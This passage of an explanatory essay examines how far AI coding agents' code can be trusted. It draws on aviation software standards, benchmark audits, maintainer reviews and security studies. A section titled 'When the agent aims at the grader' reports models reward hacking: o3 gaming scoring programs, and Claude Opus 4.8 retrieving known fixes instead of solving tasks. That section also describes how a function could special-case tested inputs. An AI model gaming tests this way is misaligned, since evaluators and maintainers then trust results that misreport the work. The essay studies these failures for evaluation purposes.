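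Level A also has the strictest coverage rule, modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the line with x and y, that takes three tests: one where both conditions hold, one where only x > 1 holds, and one where only y = 0 holds. A mistaken "or" fails the second test, because the division goes ahead when it shouldn't. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 such tests, while trying every combination would take 2 to the power *n*. With 36 conditions, that is 37 tests instead of about 69 billion, which would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many aviation developers called even this reduced requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

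If makers rely on a tool's output without verifying it in the usual way, they must also qualify the tool, which means providing evidence that it works. Qualification has five levels, and the first is the strictest. According to the FAA's circular, a tool that produces code for Level A software needs the first level, while one that only checks such code needs the fourth or fifth. The rules are stricter for code generators because a faulty one can put a fault into the aircraft, while a faulty checker can only overlook a fault that is already there.

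By this logic, a coding agent that wrote Level A software would need the strictest qualification if nobody verified its output, but none if engineers verified every line as they would a colleague's. The standard requires the maker to either establish that the tool is trustworthy or check everything it produces, even if the tool is usually right.

Even so, meeting every objective doesn't prove that software is safe. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, tried to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. It found that the standard seldom explains why the evidence it requires is sufficient. DO-178C also depends on a separate safety process to get the aircraft's requirements right, since software can perfectly meet bad requirements. The objectives also don't translate into a number of faults. Hayhurst and colleagues noted that nobody had found an objective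 test measure of software quality, and that the usual statistical methods for physical devices don't work for software.

Much of the confidence in the standard must therefore come from experience with software built under it, nearly all of which people wrote. If an agent met the same 71 objectives, the paperwork would look the same, but that experience would justify trusting its code only to the extent that the objectives are good at catching the kinds of faults the code has.

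### How uneven the human standard is

Published error rates for human-written software differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* put the industry average at about 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered code. In 1996, Charles Fishman reported in the magazine *Fast Company* that the three most recent versions of the Space Shuttle's flight software, each 420,000 lines long, had contained one error apiece. That is about 0.002 errors per thousand lines, or roughly 400 to 10,000 times fewer than McConnell's range. The ratio is rough because people counted these errors in different ways, but no plausible difference in counting would explain most of it.

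Fishman described the Shuttle's software group as about 260 people who worked from extremely detailed specifications, recorded every error they found and changed their process to prevent the next one. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the Shuttle's programmers were hundreds of times more careful as individuals. Few businesses would pay for such a process to get a customer list into a spreadsheet, and for most it wouldn't be worth the money.

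"As trusted as human code" can therefore mean very different things. An agent that delivered five errors per thousand lines would improve on engineers who deliver 15, but it would have been unacceptable to the Shuttle group. A fair comparison is between the agent's code and the human code it would replace, written for the same purpose and put through the same checks. Many firms would struggle to make this comparison because they have never counted how many faults in their own engineers' code reach users.

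## Why is code that reads well and passes its tests not yet trustworthy?

An agent's pull request usually contains tidy code with sensible names and a report that every test passed. These would be fairly good signs that the patch works if a colleague had written it, but they are weaker signs from an agent, because AI developers train the underlying models to produce both, and a model can do so without getting the patch right.

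### What the training rewards

An LLM is first trained to continue existing text, so it writes what programmers usually write. That is often correct, since most published code more or less works. But some common habits are wrong, such as joining columns with commas to make a CSV file, and this training favours them because they are common.

Good style is a poorer guide to correctness in AI-written code than in human-written code. Engineers who write clearly have usually understood the problem, so a reviewer learns something from how a colleague's patch reads. Suppose half of a colleague's patches are right, and that 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones read well. A patch that reads well is then right 75% of the time. Suppose an agent also gets half its patches right, but 95% of them read well whether they are right or not. A patch from the agent that reads well is still right only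 50% of the time, so the reviewer learns nothing from its style. Real agents are probably somewhere in between, since some of their mistakes do show in how the code reads.

Next, developers use reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks that come with tests. The model attempts each task several times, a computer runs the tests on each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce solutions like those that passed. A wrong solution that passes the tests gets the same reward as a correct one, so training discourages only the faults that the tests can detect.

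Suppose that before this training, 40 of 100 attempts are correct, 10 are wrong but pass the tests, and 50 fail. Afterwards, 75 are correct, 15 are wrong but pass, and 10 fail. The code is better overall, but the tests now catch only 10 of the 25 wrong attempts, whereas before they caught 50 of 60. The effect should be weaker in a real project, because its tests have different gaps from the ones used in training. Still, a maintainer can't assume that a test suite will catch as large a share of an agent's faults as it did of the engineers' faults.

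### Three sensible tests and a fourth date

The firm with the customer list bills its customers every month. It asks an agent for a function that takes one renewal date and returns the next:

```
def next_renewal(d):
    return d.replace(month=d.month % 12 + 1, year=d.year + d.month // 12)
```

The function moves the date forward by one month and, after December, adds a year. An engineer might test that 15 March 2026 gives 15 April, 28 February gives 28 March, and 15 December gives 15 January 2027. The function passes all three tests, including the change of year, where functions like this often go wrong. But it crashes on 31 January, because there is no 31 February.

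In a non-leap year it crashes on seven dates: the last three days of January and the last days of March, May, August and October. If a share *f* of all inputs triggers a fault, then *n* tests on random inputs catch it with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Here *f* is 7/365, so three random dates would expose the fault less than 6% of the time, and a 95% chance of exposing it would take about 155 dates. If the firm has 10,000 customers who joined on random days of the year, the function will crash at the first renewal for about 190 of them.

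Testers don't choose inputs at random, and a careful one would think to try the end of the month. For this function, a computer could try every date in the year. Most functions have far too many possible inputs to try them all. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters alone. The tester therefore has to guess where the faults are. Measuring coverage doesn't help find the fault in this function, because any single test runs its only line.

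The request also didn't specify whether the renewal after 31 January should fall on 28 February or 1 March. An engineer at the firm might know, or would ask. An agent has to find the answer in the surrounding code or notice that the request leaves the date open.

### What weak tests let through in real projects

SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, lets researchers measure how often wrong patches pass. It grades an agent's patch with the project's existing tests and the tests that came with the human fix for the same bug. The developer who fixed the bug wrote the new tests to check that fix, so they may miss mistakes in a different patch.

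*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to write additional tests and ran them on both the human fixes and the agents' patches. Two of the researchers examined by hand the cases where a patch behaved differently from the human fix. They found 345 faulty patches that the benchmark had counted as successes. In one task, the curve-fitting routine in seaborn, a Python library for charts, had to handle missing data. The original test had missing values in both x and y. An IBM agent's patch removed them from each list separately, which passed that test but gave an error when only x had a missing value, because the lists then had different lengths. The benchmark also counted faulty patches as successes because the script that read the test results had misread many results. Repairing the script exposed 143 of the 345.

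Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) later strengthened the tests more aggressively in *SWE-ABS*. They first had an LLM add tests for code that a patch affects but the old tests never ran. Then they had it write incorrect patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. They ran the stronger tests on patches from the 30 top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that professional developers had checked by hand. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the old tests, 2,184 (about one in five) failed the new ones. The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place.

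Twenty-five of the wrong patches came from one task in Django, a framework for building websites. The code had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so it passed whether or not the patch converted the password. The patches without the conversion fail when someone has entered a password of digits as a number.

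Some of these rejections may be unfair, because the human fix served as the model of correct behaviour and not every maintainer would insist on numeric passwords. The researchers had an LLM find and loosen tests that depended too closely on the fix's details, but the LLM could have misjudged which tests those were. Even if half the rejections were unfair, about one in ten of the patches that passed would still be wrong. Harder tasks don't come with better tests either, since the same method could strengthen the tests about as often on SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark.

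### Patches that work but that maintainers would refuse

Stronger tests would still miss some of what a maintainer looks for. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents. The agents ran on five models and worked on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and METR didn't tell them which patches came from humans and which from AI.

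The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. On average, they rated these patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably over final details. METR treated 68% as a full score, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. On this scale, models scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by automated tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

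Because the baseline includes only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. By METR's unadjusted figures, a rate of 55% would shrink the gap to about 16 points but not eliminate it. Maintainers' scores also seemed to improve more slowly from model to model than test scores did, but this difference largely disappeared when METR included only models that had been the best of their time.

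The maintainers rejected some patches because the code was verbose or departed from the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported bug. They could find such faults by reading, even though they couldn't run the projects' automatic checks on the old code.

The study doesn't compare agents with people on equal terms. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human authors normally revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the old human patches. But METR asked reviewers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and METR thinks better instructions could have fixed many of the problems. The 24 points are best read as how much test results overstated the quality of agents' unaided first drafts at that time.

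The maintainers' personal taste probably accounts for some of METR's gap, but it can't explain the failures that He, Wang and colleagues reported in *SWE-Gate* (September 2026). They collected requirements that reviewers had raised on real pull requests and kept only those that a program could check, which excluded naming and formatting. Around these they built 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects, with separate tests for the bug and for the requirement. In one task, the program had to report an error that named any data type it couldn't save. Agents running on four models received the requirements in writing. Of the 644 repairs that fixed the bug, 221 (about 34%) broke the requirement.

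Such a requirement can matter more than the feature itself. He and colleagues describe a pull request to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The contributor's code worked as intended, but it changed a public format that other programs relied on. The reviewer suggested an optional setting instead, and the contributor agreed. A test of the new feature would have passed with either version, but the contributor's first version could have broken programs written for the old format.

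The 34% shows that a maintainer can't count on an agent to follow a requirement just because it is in the instructions. It is not an estimate for everyday work, because He and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which a repair could fix the bug and still break the requirement.

Newer models may not close the gap on their own. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of two families. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks on a smaller version of SWE-bench, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. But on the 71 tasks both solved, static analysis found no reliable difference in the quality of their patches. Two DeepSeek models gave the same result on the 56 tasks both solved. If anything, the newer models' patches needed slightly more memory.

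This is fairly weak evidence that quality has not improved. The models were told only to make a repair, and on most tasks one of the analysis tools found no difference between the two patches, so a better model had little chance to show it. METR's maintainers could judge more than these tools can, and most of the improvement they saw from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

### Grading code the way a maintainer would

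Cognition, the company behind Devin, has built a benchmark called FrontierCode to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer lists "blockers", which are faults that would stop a merge, and lesser points such as readability. A patch with any blocker scores zero. Any other patch earns a score based on the listed points it meets, weighted by importance.

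Several of the checks imitate what a good reviewer does. One runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes with the bug still present doesn't detect it. Another checks whether the patch changes files it didn't need to change.

One task asked for a new function to print every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same output, so ordinary tests would pass. But if an engineer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still go to the screen. The maintainer had made this flaw a reason to block the change.

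In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on FrontierCode, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark at the end of October, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Both models had scored over 50% on the previous version. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since.

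These scores differ from the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. The *Coding Agent Index Methodology* from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that also runs the benchmark, says that a patch without blockers scores between 70% and 100%. If Cognition's averages follow the same rule, Opus 5.5's score of 45.5% means that between 46% and 65% of its attempts had no blocker.

The new version gives more weight to what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent could infer from the request and the code. If a bug report describes a fault in one place and parallel code has the same fault, a thorough agent fixes both. Similarly, nobody at the firm mentioned the end of the month when they asked for the renewal function, but anyone who thought about how billing works would have realised it mattered.

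Ordinary human code probably wouldn't score 100% either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's model solution differs from the one the project merged. Cognition's checks frequently found edge cases the merged code had missed, and one found a security hole in a project's own version. FrontierCode therefore measures agents against a stricter standard than many human patches meet. Cognition keeps the tasks secret so that they don't end up in training data, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the blockers are reasonable.

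### When the agent aims at the grader

The renewal function passed its tests by accident, but models sometimes learn to pass tests without doing the task, because reinforcement learning rewards a pass however the model achieves it. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a crude renewal function could recognise the three tested dates and return the expected answers. The formula for random tests would then be useless, because the tests would cover exactly the inputs on which the code works.

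METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that OpenAI's model o3 reward hacked, or raised its score without doing the task as intended, in 0.7% of its runs on METR's HCAST tasks. It did so more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in every run of one of those tasks. On RE-Bench, the model could read the entire scoring program, which may have given it the idea and made the program easier to fool. METR adds that harder tasks or differences in the software around the model could also explain the gap. The model is old now, but the possible effect of seeing the scoring program is still relevant because a coding agent in an ordinary project can usually read the tests and often edit them.

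More recent models have also passed tests by looking up the answer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro for Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In 63% of the tasks it solved, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. Its scores dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the projects' histories and restricted internet access. An AI agent classified the runs and may have got some wrong, but the drop in scores separately supports the same conclusion.

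Finding a known fix is good engineering in everyday work, but a score earned this way predicts little about how well an AI will fix a bug that nobody has fixed before, such as one in a firm's own billing code.

Evaluators have started to defend their benchmarks against cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, advises that graders must capture what the evaluator intended and resist gaming by the models they score. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a benchmark that lets agents use the internet but gives them a zero if they consult a source that contains the solution. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* now tracks a reward-hacking rate, the share of attempts that would have passed but score zero for breaking such rules.

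A model can also pick up a grader's quirks without tricking it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, explains why versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built an automatic grader to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the grader happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or similar creatures. The model learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of its answers to train later models. If a grader of code slightly preferred long comments or unnecessary error handling, the same process could spread those habits, and far fewer people would notice them than noticed the goblins.

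An agent that has learned to satisfy its grader would probably do good work where the automatic checks match what the maintainer wants, and would be least reliable where only the maintainer knows what that is.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can be too strict as well as too weak. Suppose the firm's test suite checks that a renewal on 31 January moves to 28 February. A function that moves it to 1 March will fail, even though nobody told the programmer which date to use.

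OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro. The best models' scores on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken. Experienced engineers, with five assigned to each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier advice that other developers use the benchmark.

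The engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks. About another quarter of the benchmark had a different main fault, usually tests that demanded details absent from the instructions, or instructions that were vague or misleading. Either fault could make a correct patch fail. The original human fix still passes because the tests came with it, so overly strict tests give models that look up the fix an advantage over models that work out a good one of their own.

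Tests that reject valid work seem to be less of a problem on SWE-bench Verified, where developers had tried to screen them out. METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where this had happened.

A benchmark score can be accurate overall even when the tests misjudge individual patches, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections offset each other in the total. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 70 are correct. If the tests reject 7 of the correct patches and accept 6 of the wrong ones, the agent scores 69%, close to its true rate of 70%. But a maintainer who merged only the patches that passed would merge 6 faulty ones and discard 7 good ones, and couldn't tell from the test results which ones they were.

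## Is AI-written code less reliable than human-written code in practice?

Benchmarks can show how often an agent's patch is wrong, but they rarely show whether a person would have done better. Researchers have to compare AI-written and human-written code to find that out, preferably in real projects.

A fair comparison needs similar tasks. If a team gives its agents the spelling corrections and its engineers the billing code, the agents' changes will cause fewer failures even if the engineers are better programmers. Researchers also need to know who wrote the code, which is hard to establish. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, checked 325 merged pull requests that a widely used dataset attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, an agent and a person had each made some in 22%, and a person had made them all in 6%. Attributions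 to humans are no more reliable, because a developer can paste in a model's code without leaving any trace.

Both kinds of code should also go through the same checks, and the comparison should count the faults that reach users. Hardly anyone has that count, so researchers use measures that are easier to collect, such as static analysis warnings, later edits to the code, or later changes that look like bug fixes. The answer depends heavily on which measure they choose.

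### The same functions, written by people and by models

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, came closest to giving humans and AI the same task. They collected 787,562 functions from open-source projects in Python, Java and C. Three models wrote a version of each function from its description and first line, and static analysis tools checked every version. Improta and colleagues sorted the warnings into six classes by the kind of change that would remove them: changes to assignments, algorithms, the interface between a function and the code that calls it, the checking of inputs and errors, timing, and the structure of functions and classes.

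| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 429,247 | 185,110 | 319,643 | 574,916 |
| Java | 202,129 | 161,056 | 242,437 | 123,180 |
| C | 224,585 | 190,828 | 277,955 | 239,334 |

The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B for C. Human-written code had neither the most warnings nor the fewest in any language, but in Python it had more than twice as many as GPT-3.5 Turbo's code.

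Almost half of the warnings for human-written Python code, 202,259 of them, are for using a name that begins with an underscore, which marks it as internal to other code. Improta and colleagues note that experienced programmers often do this on purpose. Without this warning, the human total falls to about 227,000, while GPT-3.5's total falls by only about 7,000 and DeepSeek-Coder's by at most about 13,000. Human-written code then has about 1.3 times as many warnings as GPT-3.5's code, down from 2.3 times, and far fewer than DeepSeek-Coder's instead of far more.

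Function length matters about as much. The human Python functions averaged 12.8 lines and GPT-3.5's averaged 6.8. Per thousand lines, the human code had roughly 118 warnings and GPT-3.5's had 95, or 62 and 92 without the underscore warning. So with that warning excluded, GPT-3.5 looks better per function but worse per line. Doing the same job in fewer lines is an advantage, but Improta and colleagues think the models' functions were short partly because they left out error handling and unusual cases. Static analysis can't settle which measure is fairer, because it doesn't show which functions work.

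The kinds of defect are probably more informative than the totals. In Java, the most common warning in human-written code was for methods with too many branches, which is typical of old code that has gradually grown to handle more cases. The models often left in debugging messages, and in all three languages they declared parameters that the function never used. Most unused parameters are harmless, but a renewal function that ignores the customer's billing period could bill a yearly customer every month.

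These models are old, and they wrote single functions without seeing the project. Improta and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 of the tasks and got defect warnings on about two thirds of them. They had picked tasks that tended to produce warnings, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary work.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

A function that looks fine on its own may still make a project harder to work on. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 open-source projects that started using the Cursor editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It uses a difference-in-differences method, which counts as Cursor's effect only the growth beyond that of the other projects over the same months. For example, if warnings rose by 50% in the Cursor projects and by 15% in the others, the effect of Cursor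 would be 1.5 / 1.15, or an increase of about 30%.

The Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but this advantage was gone after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both increases lasted. Complexity here is an estimate of how hard the code is to follow, based on things like conditions nested inside other conditions.

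When He and colleagues accounted for the growth of the code in a second analysis, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, which suggests that the projects had more warnings mainly because they had more code. Complexity was still about 9% higher. By contrast, Improta and colleagues found that models write simpler functions than people do. The difference in tasks may explain this, since a model that fills in one function from a short description has less opportunity to add complexity than an agent that builds a feature across many files.

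A Cursor configuration file shows that someone on the project tried the tool, but not how much they used it, and the comparison projects may have used other AI tools. Both problems should make the estimated effects too small, and the effects were larger in projects where Cursor users did most of the work.

### Problems that stay in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make code harder to change later, in 302,579 commits (recorded changes) marked as involving an AI tool. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, then checked whether the problems that commit introduced were still in the latest version.

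About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem. Most of the problems (89%) were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't usually break it. The AI commits removed slightly more smells than they added. But they added more correctness problems than they removed, and about 1.5 security problems for every one they removed.

Correctness problems were also concentrated, with all 28,931 coming from 1,650 commits, about one in 180. Most were references to something the code never defined, and a single missing definition can probably trigger many warnings. A team that reads only a sample of its agents' changes could easily miss the few that cause most of the harm.

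Overall, 22.7% of the problems that Liu and colleagues tracked remained in the code. They deliberately included no human figure for comparison because they couldn't reliably identify commits that involved no AI. People also leave smells in their code for years, so 22.7% might be better or worse than the figure for human-written code.

### Do people have to fix agents' code more often?

Rahman and colleagues did compare agents' code with human code. They followed each line that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 projects until someone changed it or 2025 ended. Agents' lines were about 17% less likely than human lines in the same project to be changed at any given time when every pull request counted equally, but there was no reliable difference when every line counted equally.

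Rahman and colleagues use an invented project to explain the problem. One pull request adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later. Another 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the added lines, but they all come from 1% of the pull requests. Their main analysis counts by pull request, which seems right for a maintainer who wants to know what to expect from a typical pull request.

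Developers change lines to extend features as well as to fix faults, so fixes are a better measure of reliability than changes overall. In some studies, agents' code needs fixing more often than human code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 2026) found that a verified fix followed 4.5% of merged agent pull requests within 30 days. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects, which implies a human rate of a little under 3%. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found that agents' lines needed corrective changes at a 49% higher rate than human lines.

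Other researchers found the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that seemed to have caused the bugs, and found that such changes made up a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined more than 60 million bug-fix commits and found that the previous change to the same file came from an AI less often than chance would predict. This second result is weak evidence despite the large sample, because the previous change often has nothing to do with the bug.

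The count of verified fixes is probably the best of the four, because it compares pull requests within the same projects and someone confirmed that the changes it counts were fixes. But it may make agents look worse than they are. The agent that wrote the original code also wrote 69.6% of the fixes to agents' merged code. If developers can request a correction in one sentence, they may merge an agent's code early and correct it later, whereas an engineer writing the code would have made the same correction before merging.

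*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) later analysed the same code in 88 ways to test how far such results depend on the method. For agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choice of method changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, the result depended on whether every line counted as separate evidence. When it did, 15 of 22 analyses showed Devin's lines changing sooner than human ones. But lines in one project often change together, and when the analyses allowed for that, only three of the 22 still showed a difference, about as many as when the labels were randomly shuffled.

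They also checked how well simple rules can tell a fix from other changes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with human judgement and 1 is perfect agreement, keyword rules scored 0.38 and language models scored about 0.7. On their data, Xia and Miller's finding about corrective changes depended on whether keyword rules or language models classified the changes. This makes the 49% less reliable than it looks, along with any other result that relies on finding the word "fix" in a description.

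### A controlled test, and why the studies disagree

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, measured maintainability more directly, by having people maintain the code. Nearly all of their 151 participants were professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others were then randomly assigned one of the resulting programs and had to extend it without AI.

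In the first stage, using an AI assistant cut the median time by 30.7%. The second group, who worked on the resulting code, took about as long whether or not the first developer had used AI, and the quality of the code they produced did not differ significantly. So the developers who used AI seem to have saved time without creating extra work for the next developer.

This is good evidence about a fairly narrow case. The experiment took place in late 2024, mostly before coding agents, so developers worked alongside the assistant and could fix its mistakes. Everyone worked on the same application and the same feature. The first author works for CodeScene, which sells code analysis, and one of the measures was CodeScene's own quality score. The time people took doesn't depend on that score.

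Borg and colleagues seem to contradict the Cursor study, but much of the difference is between a rate and a total. Suppose the firm with the customer list used to add 10,000 lines a year with five faults per thousand, or 50 faults. Using agents, it adds 30,000 lines a year with four faults per thousand, or 120 faults. Each line is more reliable, but the engineers have more than twice as many faults to deal with. Borg and colleagues' experiment couldn't show this effect because everyone was asked for the same feature, while the Cursor projects were free to grow and did.

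Supervision probably explains some of the rest. An engineer using an assistant may accept its suggestions one at a time, while an agent submits a finished pull request, and the higher fix rates come from agents' pull requests. Results for "AI-written code" in general mix several ways of working, so a team should look for studies of the one it uses.

### Security

Security needs separate treatment because users usually can't see when it is missing. Improta and colleagues found at least one security warning in 5.6% of human-written Python functions, compared with 5.7% to 8.0% of those written by the models. In Java, the figures were 3.0% for humans and 6.1% to 19.6% for the models.

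In C, by contrast, human code had more high-severity warnings than any model's, mostly because the human functions were about two to four times as long. Per thousand lines, human code had about 1.8 such warnings, compared with 1.5 for gpt-oss-20B, 1.9 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 5.8 for DeepSeek-Coder.

Newer tests run the code and attack it. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 known vulnerabilities. In each task, an agent rewrites the part of a program that contained the vulnerability, which may be a function, a file or a larger part of the project. One set of hidden tests checks that the code works, and another carries out the attack. The instructions describe only what the code should do. In one task, the agent must write code that builds and runs a command to attach a disk, but it isn't told that an attacker might slip a second command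 into the input.

| | Range across six models |
|---|---|
| Tasks where the code worked | 73.6% to 91.3% |
| Tasks where it worked and resisted the attack | 16.4% to 25.1% |

The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3. Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score, 25.1%. Its code worked on at least 73.6% of the tasks, so at least about two thirds of its working solutions were vulnerable to the attack. A user who checked only that the feature worked would have accepted them.

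Wu and colleagues didn't test any people, but the original code provides a rough comparison. They chose 150 cases in which that code worked but was vulnerable, and favoured cases where the fix was large. The score of 25% shows that strong models in 2026 usually make security mistakes that earlier programmers made, at least when nobody mentions security, but because of how the cases were chosen, it doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people.

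An agent may also copy a vulnerability from the project it is working on. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested agents on each task twice, changing only how secure the similar code elsewhere in the project was. On 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. Agents produced secure solutions less often next to insecure code with every model tested (Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3).

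The effect was much smaller when the agents wrote a new web application next to unrelated ones. Insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of results that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbouring applications. The difference makes sense, since an agent completing part of an existing program has more reason to imitate it.

This could easily happen to the firm with the customer list, whose export still lets spreadsheet formulas through. If the firm asks an agent to write a supplier export, the agent will find the customer export and may well write the new one the same way. Maintainers normally want new code to match the code around it.

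Sun and colleagues then asked the agents to look for bugs in the vulnerable code they had written, and the agents found the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain their choice, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed code elsewhere in the project. So they often knew enough to avoid the mistake but didn't apply that knowledge while writing. Telling them to be careful about security helped somewhat but didn't stop the copying. People copy insecure code too, and nobody has measured on the same tasks whether they do so more or less often than agents.

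### Outages blamed on AI

In a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026, 81% said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, *AI code causes real world production outages*, 2026). The research firm Coleman Parkes carried out the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools (InfoQ, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*, 2026).

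The 81% measures what leaders believe, and it would be high even if AI code were no worse than human code. Suppose a company has three incidents in six months and AI wrote half of its code. If both halves are equally likely to fail, the chance that at least one incident involves AI code is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. To show anything about reliability, the survey would also have needed to cover incidents linked to human code and how much of the code AI and humans each wrote.

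Individual faults are better documented, because companies that publish their code also publish its history. Liu and colleagues describe one at Firecrawl, whose software collects text from websites for AI models. Devin made a change meant to restore how the code handled its cache, a store of earlier results. The new code passed on a variable, `cache`, that the function never defined, so the function crashed whenever it reached that line. Firecrawl's maintainer fixed it 42 days later. Simple static analysis can detect this kind of mistake, so the delay shows a weakness in the project's checks as well as in Devin.

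They found a less noticeable fault in Data Formulator, a Microsoft tool for exploring data. GitHub Copilot had added code that inserted a table name from the user directly into a database query. A malicious user could have put commands in that name and possibly read or changed other data. The code stayed in the project for several weeks before the maintainer rewrote it. There is no sign that anyone exploited it, and neither case was an outage. The two cases show that such faults get past companies' checks, but not how often this happens.

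### Current models and older ones

The studies with the best human comparisons mostly cover old tools, and the tests of the newest models have no human comparison at all.

| Study | AI tools | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | Assistants of late 2024 | Same feature, with and without AI |
| He and colleagues | Cursor, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Similar projects without Cursor |
| Improta and colleagues | Mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo, gpt-oss-20B, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder | Same functions |
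| Rahman and colleagues | Agents' pull requests up to August 2025 | Same projects |
| Xia and Miller | Agents, May 2025 to May 2026 | Same projects |
| Liu and colleagues | Five assistants, January 2024 to March 2026 | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Six models of 2026, including Claude Fable 5 | None |
| Sun and colleagues | Five models of 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | None |

It is fairly well established that working code from 2026 models is often insecure when the request doesn't mention security, and that agents pick up vulnerabilities from the code around them. We don't know whether these models cause more or fewer faults than the engineers they might replace. We also don't know how hard their code is to maintain, because the one experiment in which people had to maintain AI-written code predates these models.

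The older results could overstate or understate how reliable today's agents are. Newer models make fewer mistakes on a task of a given size, but people now give them much larger tasks, and a mistake is harder to find in a day's worth of code than in a single function.

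## Can reviewers keep up with the code that AI writes?

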